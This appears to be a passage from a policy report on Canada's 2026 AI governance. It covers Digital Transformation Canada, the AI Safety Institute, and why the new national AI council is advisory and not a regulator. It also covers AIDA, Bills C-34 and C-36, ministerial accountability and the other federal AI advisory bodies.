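Digital Transformation Canada is the new federal organization for developing, buying and using technology. Carney launched it on 3 September 2026 and appointed Patrick Pichette as chief executive. Pichette, who now also sits on the council, was Google's chief financial officer from 2008 to 2015 and later became a partner at Inovia Capital, a Montréal venture capital firm.

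According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada* (2026), the organization takes over:

- all of Shared Services Canada, the longstanding federal IT department;
- the Canadian Digital Service, which builds online services and was part of Employment and Social Development Canada;
- selected functions of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees how departments are managed;
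- selected functions of Public Services and Procurement Canada, the government's main purchasing department.

Joël Lightbound, the Minister of Government Transformation, Public Works and Procurement, is responsible for it. A federal decision about AI can fall to Solomon if it concerns industry and to Lightbound if it concerns the government's own systems, and buying from a Canadian AI company concerns both.

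The organization is to help Canadian companies "test, scale, and commercialise" their products by buying from them. The government calls this being a "strategic anchor customer", meaning a large early buyer whose contract provides income and reassures other customers, especially abroad. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa taps Patrick Pichette to lead new digital transformation agency*, reports that the organization is also to give public servants a shared set of AI and digital tools and improve departments' online services.

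Federal purchases from Canadian AI firms have been small so far. In June, The Logic named Cohere and Ada, which makes customer-service software, as suppliers. Start-ups have long complained that selling to Ottawa involves too much paperwork. In April, the government announced a procurement programme for small firms. In BetaKit's *AI strategy pillars, new SMB procurement program revealed*, Lee Reynolds said the programme could open a door that had been "very hard for early-stage companies to open", if it delivered on its intent.

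Funding is larger than before, with $1 billion over five years in the November budget for a Government Transformation Fund, as Pringle (2026) reported in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*. There is also a fellowship programme to bring in outside experts for short periods, which Pringle puts at $17.6 million and Osborne at $21.8 million. The government plans to introduce a Digital Transformation Canada Act, so Parliament will have a say in the organization's final form.

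Osborne found no further details of the projects that the $1 billion would support. The money could pay for systems that the government runs with Canadian suppliers, similar to France's secure messaging service for its public servants, or for renting more foreign software. The council could advise on this choice before the large contracts begin, and on how much extra to pay, or how much quality to give up, for a Canadian product. Buying a weaker system to help a local company would conflict with the organization's other purpose of improving public services.

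On 19 November, Pichette told the House of Commons committee on government operations that he had taken the job for $1 a year and would give a government stipend to charity, according to CP24's *New federal 'digital transformation' chief says he took the job for $1* (2026). MPs questioned him closely about his business interests. He had sat on Cohere's board from 2025 until September 2026, but said he had "cut all ties" with the company and was working with the federal ethics commissioner. He had also resigned from Inovia, though he remained a "passive shareholder" and was setting up a blind trust, in which a trustee manages a person's investments without consulting them.

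The questions were fair, because Pichette's organization buys AI for the government and Cohere sells it. Hemmadi notes that he led Inovia's investment in Cohere. A blind trust may help less than usual because stakes in private companies and venture funds are hard to sell, so Pichette may have a good idea of what the trust still holds. If he has an indirect interest in Cohere through Inovia, keeping him out of decisions about the company would be a stronger safeguard.

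Departments must also decide how much judgement to leave to people. In the strategy, the government promises a "human-in-the-loop" approach, in which a person checks the system's output, for "meaningful decisions and tasks", but it does not define "meaningful". Refusing someone a pension is surely included, but flagging the application for extra checks, which could delay it by months, may not be. The same budget keeps the government on course to cut the public service by 10% by 2029. If fewer officials have to review more decisions, many may approve whatever the system recommends. The council could advise departments to measure how often reviewers overrule the system, and to treat a very low rate as a reason to investigate.

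### The AI Safety Institute and the promises on risk

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is the federal body that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The previous government launched it in November 2024 with an initial $50 million. In the new strategy, the government commits another $50 million to expand the institute's work and assigns it to track emerging risks, do technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". Such an evaluation might test whether a model deceives users or helps them plan a cyberattack.

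The strategy does not give the institute the power to demand a model before its release or keep a dangerous one off the market. The institute will depend on the cooperation of AI companies, most of them foreign, and of partners such as Australia's AI safety institute, with which Canada is sharing expertise on evaluation. The second $50 million is a tenth of the amount for the Canadian Tech Growth Fund, and the strategy does not specify how many years it has to last. The institute could not test every important model on that budget, so the council could advise it on whether to concentrate on the most powerful foreign systems or on those that Canadian hospitals and departments are about to buy. Yoshua Bengio is well placed to contribute to this advice. He founded LawZero, a Montréal non-profit that is developing AI designed to be safe from the start and that the strategy presents alongside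 Cohere as a Canadian strength.

The main commitments for children are legal. The government promises to protect their personal information, make chatbots safer and give people legal tools against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Ministers have already put part of this into privacy and online safety bills, so the council is late to advise on the basic design, though Parliament can still amend the bills. *A safe and sovereign Canada* (Government of Canada, 2026), a chapter of the November budget, includes protecting children online among its main measures. Osborne reports that the budget proposes $176.3 million over five years for a commission to oversee both laws. This is much more than the institute received and makes the government's spending on protection look less meagre than it did in June.

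The commitments to workers are softer. The government wants AI to be "pro-worker", meaning it should help people do their jobs, not replace them. It promises to review training for mid-career workers, to bring employers and unions together in "workforce alliances", and to have Statistics Canada track the effects of AI on jobs. None of this gives workers a new right, such as a say before their employer introduces AI. As evidence for its approach, the government cites an OECD survey in which 80% of workers said AI had improved their performance. But the survey covered people working in manufacturing and finance, and would have missed those who had already lost their jobs to AI.

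The strategy makes one broad promise on democracy, which is to protect elections and institutions from foreign interference and misinformation produced with AI. It does not name an agency, method or budget. The council therefore has more freedom here than on almost any other subject and can recommend the basic approach, such as requiring labels on synthetic political advertising or funding tools that help journalists check suspicious material. Mila, the Montréal AI institute, has already developed one such tool.

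### Fast adoption and testing before use

The government's argument that trust speeds up adoption is plausible over ten years. Canadians are divided on whether AI is good for society (34%) or harmful (36%), according to the strategy, and a serious accident could discourage many of them from using it. In the short term, however, a department or hospital has to choose between using a system now and testing it first.

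Students may face this conflict soon. The government has promised all post-secondary students access to "trusted AI agents", programs that can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. If students get the agents before the promised certification scheme has criteria, "trusted" will mean only that an official or a university chose them.

Waiting can also do harm. At St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, an AI system called CHARTWatch monitors patients and warns staff when someone is likely to get worse. The strategy cites a study in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* that found a 26% fall in unexpected deaths on the ward after the hospital began using it. A rule that had delayed the system by a year could have led to more deaths. But people know the system works because researchers measured the results, and other hospitals can now adopt it with more confidence. For some systems, the best course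 may be to start on one ward and expand only if the results are good.

Testing would probably slow adoption less than its critics fear. Among Canadian businesses that do not use AI, 78% told Statistics Canada that they did not see how it would benefit their goods or services. A testing requirement would not have stopped these firms, since they had no use for AI in mind. It would mostly affect products that make important decisions about people, such as software that ranks job applicants, where the case for testing first is strongest.

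Deciding who should do the checking is harder. Companies could test their own products, but in an interview quoted by Hislop, the columnist Andrew Coyne warned that competition can push them to release products before adequate safeguards are in place. The computer scientist Francine Berman compared digital technology to the car, which gradually became safer through better design, regulation and public pressure. Her comparison supports regulation, but not necessarily testing before use, because millions of people were driving long before most of those improvements. The AI Safety Institute evaluates models, but a model that passes its tests could still perform badly in a particular hiring system with particular data.

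The government can act fastest on its own purchases. Since 2019, a Treasury Board directive has required departments to assess the likely impact of automated decision systems before using them. Lightbound could go further without a new law by making independent testing a condition of large AI contracts. Canadian suppliers that passed could show the results to foreign customers, though a small company might struggle to pay for the tests.

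A similar rule for private companies would need legislation. An earlier bill would have placed obligations on "high-impact" AI systems, but Solomon told The Canadian Press in December 2025 that he would bring back the bill's privacy provisions and not its wide-ranging rules for AI, paNOW reported. If the council recommended mandatory testing for hiring software, it would be asking him to reconsider a decision he made before the council existed.

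## Why the council is advisory and not a regulator

The council could ask Solomon to reconsider, but it could not impose mandatory testing itself. That would take a regulator, a body with legal power to set, apply or enforce binding rules. The government also plans to create one. In September 2026, about two weeks before Carney launched the council, Solomon promised a technology regulator "with teeth", according to Nichols (2026) in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*.

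### The powers of a regulator

Regulators vary, but they usually have some of the six powers in this table. The council's published mandate includes none of them.

| Power | What the council can do | Who has the power, or would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Make binding rules | Recommend a rule | Parliament; Cabinet, where a law lets it make regulations |
| Demand information | Ask for it | The Privacy Commissioner, who can compel evidence |
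| Inspect | Visit if invited | The Privacy Commissioner, who can enter business premises |
| Give orders | Urge someone to act | Under Bill C-34, a new commission, which could make a platform block certain sexual content |
| Fine | Nothing | Courts; under the 2026 bills, the same commission |
| License | Nothing | Health Canada, for AI sold as a medical device; nobody for AI in general |

A Canadian government needs legal authority to make a company open its records or pay a penalty, and it cannot create that authority just by announcing a new body. By early December 2026, there was no sign of any law that gave the council such authority. This is stronger evidence that the council is advisory than the lack of any mention of powers in the October release, because the release is short and the council's terms of reference are still unpublished.

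Cabinet can use the Inquiries Act, without a new bill, to appoint commissioners who may summon witnesses and demand documents. A public inquiry still ends in recommendations, so a body can have one of the six powers and still be advisory. The council would be much stronger if it could require an AI company to hand over its safety tests. At present it relies on what companies choose to share and on what its members already know, though Yoshua Bengio's knowledge is extensive.

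### Who answers for a decision

Only one sentence in the Prime Minister of Canada's October release directly addresses who decides: "responsible ministers and departments will remain accountable for policy decisions and implementation". The word "remain" means that creating the council does not transfer any of this accountability. Because the sentence also covers implementation, a department cannot excuse a badly run programme by saying the council recommended it.

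Suppose the council advised the government to guarantee computing power for a group of start-ups, the start-ups failed, and the public had to pay. In the House of Commons, opposition MPs would question the minister who had approved the guarantee. A committee could call the minister and the deputy minister, the department's most senior public servant, who is legally required to answer committees' questions about matters such as financial controls. It could also summon council members, but they could truthfully reply that they had only given advice.

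Ministerial responsibility is a convention, so no court enforces it. Ministers seldom resign over their departments' mistakes, and a government with a majority, like Carney's, can usually protect them. In practice, the convention only requires a minister to defend a decision in public and the rest of Cabinet to support it or leave. It also gives ministers a respectable reason to refuse advice, since they will take the blame if the decision turns out badly.

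A minister who answers for a decision does not have to reveal the advice behind it. The Access to Information Act lets departments withhold advice to ministers, and it excludes Cabinet papers altogether. MPs may therefore not know that the council recommended something different, in which case they can't ask the minister why the advice was not followed.

The "small team" in the PCO does not change this division of responsibility, because the PCO does not inspect or fine AI companies and supporting the council gives it no authority to do so. The team will presumably arrange meetings, prepare papers and take recommendations to the right departments. Its location could still help the council a lot, because PCO officials examine other departments' proposals before Cabinet sees them. An official who knows the council's recommendations can ask ISED why its proposal ignores them. The PCO also has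 a senior AI post. The Logic's *Innovation department's top AI official elevated to new role in Privy Council* reported that Mark Schaan would move from ISED to become deputy secretary to the cabinet for artificial intelligence.

### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada came closest to creating a general AI regulator with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which the government introduced in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27. The act would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks, monitor the results, and tell the minister if a system caused material harm.

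The minister would have held most of the enforcement powers, including the power to demand records, require an audit, or order a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. An Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner could have exercised many of these powers on the minister's behalf. The most serious offences would have carried a maximum fine of $25 million or 5% of a company's global revenue, whichever was greater, and individuals could have gone to prison.

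AIDA would also have allowed the minister to set up a committee to give advice on the law. The committee, the nearest equivalent to today's council, would have had none of the minister's powers. Canada now has an AI adviser but no AI enforcer, though it could have had both under one statute if AIDA had passed.

Critics objected to the bill because it left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations and because the commissioner would have been an official in the department that promoted the AI industry. In 2023 the government proposed amendments that would have listed the main kinds of high-impact system and strengthened the commissioner's role. The House industry committee spent months on the privacy part of Bill C-27 and had not yet voted on AIDA when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025. Prorogation ended the session and killed the bill, and according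 to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), this left Canada "without specific and broad-based federal AI regulation".

### Existing privacy law

Some binding rules already apply to AI. The federal private-sector privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), covers personal information that organizations collect, use or disclose in commercial activities. Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) describes a similar scope for the proposed replacement. A company that trains a chatbot on customers' messages has to follow the privacy rules, but those rules may not address a model that helps someone plan a cyberattack, because the company may not have misused any personal information.

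The Privacy Commissioner, who reports to Parliament and not to a minister, enforces PIPEDA. He can compel evidence and publish findings, but in most cases he can only recommend a remedy. If the company refuses, someone has to take it to the Federal Court.

The Clearview AI case showed the limits of that arrangement. The American company had copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police a tool for searching them. In February 2021, the federal commissioner and his counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta found that it had broken privacy law, and told it to stop and to delete the images of people in Canada. Clearview disagreed, and the federal commissioner could not order it to comply. The three provincial authorities could, and did so that December. MLT Aikins' *Implications of Canada's proposed privacy overhaul Bill C-36 for organizations* notes that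 those provinces have their own private-sector privacy laws.

The commissioner makes recommendations much like the council's, but unlike the council, he can make a company produce evidence first and can ask a judge to act on the recommendations afterwards.

### The bills of 2026

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, is the nearest thing to AI regulation now before Parliament. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and require operators of regulated social media and chatbot services to "act responsibly". For chatbots, the summary in the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists measures to reduce harmful content and behaviour and to make sure someone intervenes in a crisis. Operators would also have to give the commission a digital safety plan. The law firm Osler expects the act to be among the first in Canada to put direct safety duties on chatbot operators (*Bill C-34 at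 a glance*, 2026).

Much would still depend on later decisions. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and a persistent critic of the bill, counts roughly 50 key decisions that it leaves to Cabinet and to a commission that does not yet exist (Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*). One MP defended this by claiming that a bill settling everything would run to 1,500 pages, which Geist found implausible (Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, who supports regulation, welcomed the bill as a first step but thought its effectiveness would depend heavily on the details (Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*).

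The council cannot write the regulations that would supply the missing details, but ministers could ask for its advice on them long after Parliament has voted.

The government introduced C-34 on 10 June 2026, and the main debate in the House began on 21 October. By 5 December the heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill must still pass the House and then the Senate.

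Solomon introduced Bill C-36 five days after C-34. It is the third attempt in six years to reform federal private-sector privacy law, and it would give the regulator power to make orders and impose penalties (Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026)). *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) gives maximum penalties of $10 million or 3% of global revenue, while *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (Parliament Audit, 2026) gives $25 million or 5%. The lower figures are probably for ordinary violations and the higher ones for serious offences, as in Bill C-27.

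C-36 would also give people rights concerning automated decisions, such as the refusal of a loan. But it contains no equivalent of AIDA, as the law firm Gowling WLG points out. Companies would have no general duty to assess an AI system's risks before it harmed someone, though that person would have more rights afterwards.

The privacy bill would move private-sector enforcement from the Privacy Commissioner to the new commission, which would be renamed the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. The campaign group OpenMedia objects that the commission would be appointed by Cabinet and report to Solomon, who is also trying to attract AI investors (OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36*). Critics made much the same objection to AIDA's commissioner. The objection is reasonable, but a commission that can issue fines under its own statute should be harder for a minister to steer than an official in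 the minister's department.

In July, the Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026) listed the bill at second reading, with no debate yet. In mid-September, Rijo expected the bill's passage to depend on the fall session. As of early December, nothing indicated that it had become law.

### One recommendation, from the council to a fine

Suppose the council recommends requiring organizations to report serious AI incidents, meaning those in which an AI system contributes to a death, a serious injury or a large financial loss. The idea would fit the government's plans. In the strategy, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada mentions "monitoring and reporting on AI incidents" as a way to show people which systems are safe, but none of the listed actions creates a reporting scheme. AIDA would have created one for high-impact systems.

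The recommendation would probably go first to the PCO team, which would brief the Prime Minister. It could stop there if officials considered it premature or Carney preferred to spend his time on something else, and no published rule would require anyone to tell the council why. If Carney liked the idea, he would still have to choose a minister to lead. Solomon is the obvious candidate, but chatbots fall partly to Marc Miller, hospitals to the health minister, and the government's own systems to Joël Lightbound.

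Solomon's officials would then have to decide what counts as an incident. For example, they would have to decide whether a hospital's AI contributed to a patient's death if it failed to warn nurses that the patient was getting worse, but the nurses would not have noticed either. Companies would ask for a narrow definition and a promise that their reports stay confidential. The minister might conclude that a voluntary scheme would be enough, which would end the compulsory part of the proposal but still allow him to claim that he had followed the council's advice.

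If he decided to go ahead, he would take a formal proposal to Cabinet. The finance minister could object to the cost, or the industry minister to the burden on small firms. Cabinet meets in private and could refuse or postpone the plan without announcing that it had considered it.

With Cabinet's approval, government lawyers would draft a bill. The minister of justice must prepare a Charter Statement for every government bill, explaining how it could affect constitutional rights. The statement for C-34 came four months after the bill (Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026)). A reporting bill would probably involve the right against unreasonable search and seizure, since companies would have to hand over records. The statement cannot block a bill, but opponents can use it to argue against the bill.

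Parliament could reject the reporting bill, weaken it or run out of time. A majority government can usually force a bill through the House if it makes the bill a priority. In June 2026 the government cut off debate to pass its "lawful access" bill, according to Global News' *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes*. Five months later that bill was still in the Senate, where a committee amended it to strengthen its privacy safeguards (Bronskill, 2026, *Senate committee makes amendments to Liberal government's 'lawful access' bill*). If the full Senate adopts amendments, a bill must return to the House. An election or prorogation before the reporting bill passes could also kill it, as happened to AIDA.

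Even a new act might not require anyone to report incidents at first. Cabinet would probably have to set deadlines and define a "serious" incident by regulation, and it could choose when the duty to report began. Parliament Audit cites Geist's estimate that C-36 would not take effect until about 2030.

Some body would also have to receive the reports and punish those who failed to send them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute could study the reports but has no enforcement powers, so the job would more likely go to the new commission, which might not be ready. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary advised MPs to delay C-34's age ban until the commission can review companies' safety plans, MediaPolicy.ca reports, and a reporting duty could face the same delay. Once the commission was running, it could fine a company that had hidden an incident. The company could then go to court, perhaps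 arguing that safety in hospitals is a provincial responsibility. If the fine stood, the council's recommendation would have led to a binding result, but only after several years and decisions by many other people.

Other measures would achieve part of the same result sooner. The Treasury Board could, without a new law, require federal departments to report incidents with their own systems. Hospitals already have to report serious medical device incidents to Health Canada, and that requirement would cover some AI products. A council that wanted early results might do better to recommend such measures before a general law.

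### A duty to reply

If the reporting proposal failed in Parliament, everyone could see who had opposed it, but the public would probably never hear about it if it failed in the PCO, the department or Cabinet. One Canadian advisory body has some protection against its proposals failing out of public view.

The Canadian Net-Zero Emissions Accountability Act of 2021 set up the Net-Zero Advisory Body to advise the environment minister on reaching net-zero emissions by 2050. The body must send the minister an annual report, and the minister must publish the report within 30 days and respond publicly to its advice within 120 days of receiving it. The response must also address any emissions target the body recommended that differs from the minister's. Because the body exists by statute, a Prime Minister cannot abolish it without Parliament's approval.

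The Net-Zero Advisory Body is still only advisory. In 2024 it recommended that Canada cut emissions to 50–55% below 2005 levels by 2035, and the government chose 45–50%. Anyone could compare the two figures, but the body could not make the government adopt its recommendation. In December 2025 two members, including co-chair Simon Donner, resigned after Carney's government signed an energy agreement with Alberta that weakened federal climate policies. The Canadian Net-Zero Emissions Accountability Act did not require ministers to consult the body before they negotiated.

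A duty to reply would therefore make the AI council's proposals harder to ignore, though still easy to reject. Under the same rules, a minister who disliked the incident-reporting proposal would have about four months to reject it publicly or explain what would happen next. Carney could adopt those deadlines in the council's terms of reference without passing a law, but he or a successor could drop them just as easily.

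### Partnerships and missions

The council's work on partnerships and missions is harder to describe as advice. Suppose its members brought together a hospital network, a Canadian AI company and a group of investors, and gave the government a complete plan for an AI mission. The minister would still decide whether to pay for it, but would have to choose between this project and none. By then the partners would have agreed on their roles and perhaps announced what they hoped to do, and rivals might not have known there was a project they could join.

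That is more influence than a written recommendation usually brings, and "advisory" understates it. It is not regulation, because the hospital and the company could each withdraw. The council would become a regulator if it could choose who received public money, or if a company needed its approval before applying, but the published mandate allows neither. A sensible safeguard would be for the department to invite competing proposals before funding any mission that began at the council.

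Two members have public authority, but they get it from other jobs. Patrick Pichette runs Digital Transformation Canada under a minister, so he can act on some of the council's ideas about government technology. Thomas Pitfield is a senator, so he can vote on the reporting bill, propose amendments and introduce a bill of his own, though not one that spends public money. If either uses these powers to carry out a recommendation, the council may look more powerful than it is.

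### How far advice can go

In 2016 Bill Morneau, then finance minister, set up an Advisory Council on Economic Growth, led by Dominic Barton, head of the consulting firm McKinsey. Its fourteen members had no power to make decisions. That October the council recommended an infrastructure bank to attract private investors to public works, an agency to bring in foreign investment, and an increase in immigration to 450,000 people a year.

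Less than two weeks later, Morneau announced the bank, with $35 billion, and the agency. Parliament passed the law creating the Canada Infrastructure Bank in June 2017, and the bank may now invest in AI projects. Michael Sabia, who sat on Barton's council, later chaired the bank. In 2025 Carney made him Clerk of the Privy Council, the head of the department that now supports the AI council.

Barton's council probably had more effect on the infrastructure bank's design, especially the role of private investors, than on the decision to create it, because the Liberals had already promised a bank in their 2015 election platform. The government did not accept all of the council's advice. It kept its 2017 immigration target at 300,000, and it did not take up the council's suggestion to raise the public pension age, having recently cancelled such an increase.

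Barton's council succeeded mostly where the government already wanted to act and needed a plan. It had a finance minister who could put its ideas into a budget. It also published its reports, so anyone can compare its recommendations with what happened. The AI council's patron is at least as powerful. If the pattern holds, the AI council will have more effect on the design of computing guarantees and health missions, which the government has already promised, than on incident reporting, which the government has barely mentioned.

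### The choice of an advisory body

There are good reasons not to give the council more power. Nobody elected its members to decide which AI products Canadians may use, and several of them invest in or run technology businesses, so they would have a conflict of interest if they could fine competitors. An advisory body is also quick to set up. Carney created the council with a news release, while the commission proposed in Bill C-34 still did not exist six months after the government introduced the bill. Ministers can also decline bad advice, whereas a bad regulation might take years to repeal.

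An advisory council is also convenient for a government that wants to appear active on AI. Ministers can announce one quickly, then answer difficult questions by saying that experts are studying the problem. That would be a poor substitute for the regulation many Canadians say they want. In an August 2025 Leger poll reported by rdnewsNOW, a large majority thought governments should regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use.

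The criticism that the government is consulting instead of acting seems unfair on chatbots and privacy, where it has put bills before Parliament, whatever their faults. The criticism is stronger for AI in hiring, lending and hospitals, where no minister since AIDA died has proposed a general duty to test systems before use or to report the harm they cause. If an MP asks about either duty and a minister replies that the council is studying it, the obvious next question is when the minister will decide.

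## "All of government" and the other AI advisory councils

On 5 October 2026, three days after the launch, a PMO spokesperson said the council would take an "all of government" approach to advising on AI, The Canadian Press reported. ISED already had an Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, but the spokesperson said it focused more on technical advice to the minister.

An all-of-government approach treats an issue across departments rather than within one minister's portfolio. The phrase gives nobody new authority. No minister sits on the council, so "all of government" can only describe how widely the members may look and whom they may talk to. Jody Thomas may be the most useful member for this because she was deputy minister of national defence and then the Prime Minister's national security adviser, a job that largely consists of getting departments to work together.

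### Who is responsible for AI in hiring

Suppose a woman in Toronto applies for jobs at a bank, a supermarket and a federal department, and all three use the same software to rank applicants. If the software marks her down for a gap in her work history, her rights depend on which employer was using it. Federal privacy law covers her application to the bank, because Ottawa regulates banks. The supermarket comes under Ontario law, which since January 2026 has required all but small employers to disclose in public job advertisements that they use AI to screen applicants. The department must follow the Treasury Board's directive on automated decisions.

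| Who | What they control |
|---|---|
| Evan Solomon, AI minister | Bill C-36, on personal information and automated decisions |
| Patty Hajdu, jobs minister, with John Zerucelli, secretary of state for labour | The Canada Labour Code, employment insurance and retraining |
| The minister of justice | The Canadian Human Rights Act, which covers discrimination by federally regulated employers |
| The President of the Treasury Board | The directive on automated decisions in departments |
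| Joël Lightbound, procurement minister | Buying technology for departments, including personnel systems |
| Provincial governments | Employment and human rights law for most other employers, and in some provinces privacy law |

The federal rules cover fewer than one in ten Canadian workers, but even for those rules, responsibility is split among five groups. Lightbound's department also has its own advisory committee on the ethics of using AI in the government's new personnel and pay system, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay*.

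One union's demands show how the work is divided among ministers. At the first meeting of the new federal council on AI and labour, CUPE (2026), Canada's largest union, asked for a ban on using automated systems to make major employment decisions such as dismissals. It also asked for a requirement that employers consult unions before introducing AI, and for better employment insurance for people who lose their jobs. The ban would fit in Solomon's privacy bill. The duty to consult would fit better in the Canada Labour Code. Hajdu's department has been consulting employers and unions on the Code since the spring, according to Global News' *Ottawa eyes Labour Code conflict intervention changes, minister says* (2026). Hajdu is also responsible for employment insurance, but the finance minister would want to know the cost of any improvements.

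With the work divided this way, each minister can reasonably leave the hardest part to someone else. No minister in the table is clearly responsible for making private employers test hiring software before they use it. Ministers can also work against each other, or against themselves. Hajdu is responsible for both labour law and the federal development agency for northern Ontario, and regional agencies distribute federal funding for AI adoption. She could be helping a company buy hiring software while her officials draft limits on its use.

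In a 2026 interim report, the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology recommended that Ottawa lead the provinces in preparing the labour market for AI. It also wanted an independent regulator to enforce testing before deployment. The council can do neither, but it could ask each minister what they plan to do about software used in hiring, compare the answers and tell the Prime Minister what is missing.

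### The other federal advisory bodies

Besides the council, five federal bodies have had the job of advising on AI policy since 2019, and four of them still exist.

| Body | Created | Host and recipient | Members | Task | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence | 2019; new members in March 2025 | ISED; advises its minister and the government | Business executives, researchers and the heads of the three national AI institutes, among others | Almost any question of AI policy | In place; latest published summary is from June 2025 |
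| Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group | February 2025 | ISED; advises its minister and the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Ten, mostly computer scientists; Yoshua Bengio chairs | Risks from AI, and the institute's priorities | In place; supposed to meet every six to eight weeks |
| AI Strategy Task Force | September 2025 | ISED; advised Solomon | 28, from business, universities and civil society | Ideas for the national strategy | Finished |
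| AI and Labour Advisory Council | First met 5 October 2026 | Host not stated; advises the government | Representatives of 12 unions, Solomon, Zerucelli and Senator Hassan Yussuff | Effects of AI on workers, and policies to deal with them | Active |
| Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence and Culture | Announced March 2026; members named 19 November | Canadian Heritage announced it with Solomon; advises the government and the cultural sector | 12, from publishing, film, music, games and research, among others | Carrying out the AI strategy in the cultural sector | Active |

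BetaKit reported that the culture council had 14 members, but the official list in Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026) has 12 names. The membership will rotate, so the number may change.

The labour council has no employer members. Employers sit with unions on a different body, the Tripartite Advisory Council, which Hajdu and Zerucelli launched in March to discuss labour policy in general (Employment and Social Development Canada's *Government of Canada creates new Tripartite Advisory Council for Labour Policy* (2026)). A council of unions can speak more frankly about workplace surveillance than one that has to agree with employers, but its advice will present only the unions' side, so someone else will have to hear from employers.

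The labour council also started late, first meeting four months after the strategy came out on 4 June. In May, Solomon had said the council grew out of a wish to keep in regular contact with union leaders, and that he wanted to show them he was developing the strategy "with labour in mind", according to BetaKit's *Canada to create AI and Labour Advisory Council, Solomon says*.

Bengio is the main link between the council and the older bodies. He chairs the safety group and is a member of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, according to ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*. Valérie Pisano was presumably on the older council too. She ran Mila, the Montréal AI institute, when Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies* that the heads of the three institutes would stay on. The National Council shares no known members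 with the labour or culture councils.

### What the older council discussed

The PMO's word "technical" doesn't fit the older council very well. The council's terms of reference cover barriers to adoption, computing infrastructure, AI in the public sector, "broader societal issues" such as labour markets, culture, democracy and national security, and anything else relevant to AI policy. The word better describes the safety group, and *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2025) uses it for that group's advice on risks.

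The older council's meetings were not especially technical either. At the June 2025 meeting, the most recent with a published summary, Treasury Board officials presented their plan for AI in the public service. Members told them to reuse open-source tools, copy what worked from one department to another, and deal with complicated procurement rules. The other topic was Canada's G7 presidency. ISED was therefore already hosting a council that advised other departments. The new council mainly adds access to the Prime Minister and the PCO.

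The summaries from 2023 are the most informative. They show members giving the government quite specific criticism while the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was before Parliament:

- In February, members thought the bill concentrated too much on how companies develop AI and too little on misuse, and warned that it might intrude on provincial powers, particularly over health data.
- In April, some suggested taxing systems that replace people. The meeting also heard that the act would be a "placeholder" for regulation until the detailed rules followed.
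- In September, they proposed adding incident reporting to a voluntary code for companies. ISED also asked them how well it had used their earlier comments on the code.

A reader can use these notes to check whether ministers heard a warning before they made a decision. Even if the council published only summaries like these, that would be much better than publishing nothing. However, ISED officials write them, and rarely attribute a view to a named member or record what the government did next.

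ISED's disclosure of the older council's meetings has also become irregular. It published summaries of at least five meetings in 2023, which matches the four to six a year in the terms of reference. The next summary is from June 2025, nineteen months after the last one of 2023, and by late August 2026 ISED had posted nothing newer. Either the council hardly met while the government was writing a national AI strategy, or it met and ISED did not post the summaries it promises. The government was replacing members in early 2025 and then fought an election, which explains part of the gap.

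The council could probably learn about all this easily. Mark Schaan, who according to The Logic moved to the PCO's senior AI post, chaired two of the older council's meetings in 2023.

### The AI Strategy Task Force

The task force worked differently from a standing council. Solomon asked its members to consult their networks, suggest "bold, practical" ideas and report back in November 2025, according to Global News. He announced 26 members in September, and the number later rose to 28. They were divided among eight themes, from research to security, but each wrote separately. They made no joint recommendations and submitted 32 reports, because some members sent more than one.

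BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force* summarizes all 348 pages of submissions. Members mostly agreed that Canada does excellent AI research but is slow to turn it into products and lacks computing power and capital. They disagreed about what to do. On regulation, Daniel Debow of Build Canada, a group that promotes pro-growth policies, wanted rules kept "clear and lightweight", while Mary Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo, wanted "red lines" for the most dangerous uses.

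Several recommendations closely match what the government later did.

| Advice | Who gave it | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Start large AI projects for the public good | Cari Covent, Ajay Agrawal | Created the AI Missions Program, starting with health |
| Name and support champions such as Cohere | Patrick Pichette | Made champions one of the strategy's six pillars |
| Buy from Canadian firms in preference to giving grants | Sonia Sennik | Promised to be a "strategic anchor customer", but kept funding programmes too |
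| Make AI literacy a national priority | Diane Gutiw | Promised free training for all Canadians |
| Copy an American tax break for investors in small companies | Michael Serbinis | Announced a version in the November 2026 budget |
| Bring AI platforms under online safety law | Taylor Owen | Included chatbots in Bill C-34 |
| Set up an independent body to monitor the government's own use of AI | Mary Wells | No sign of one by early December 2026 |
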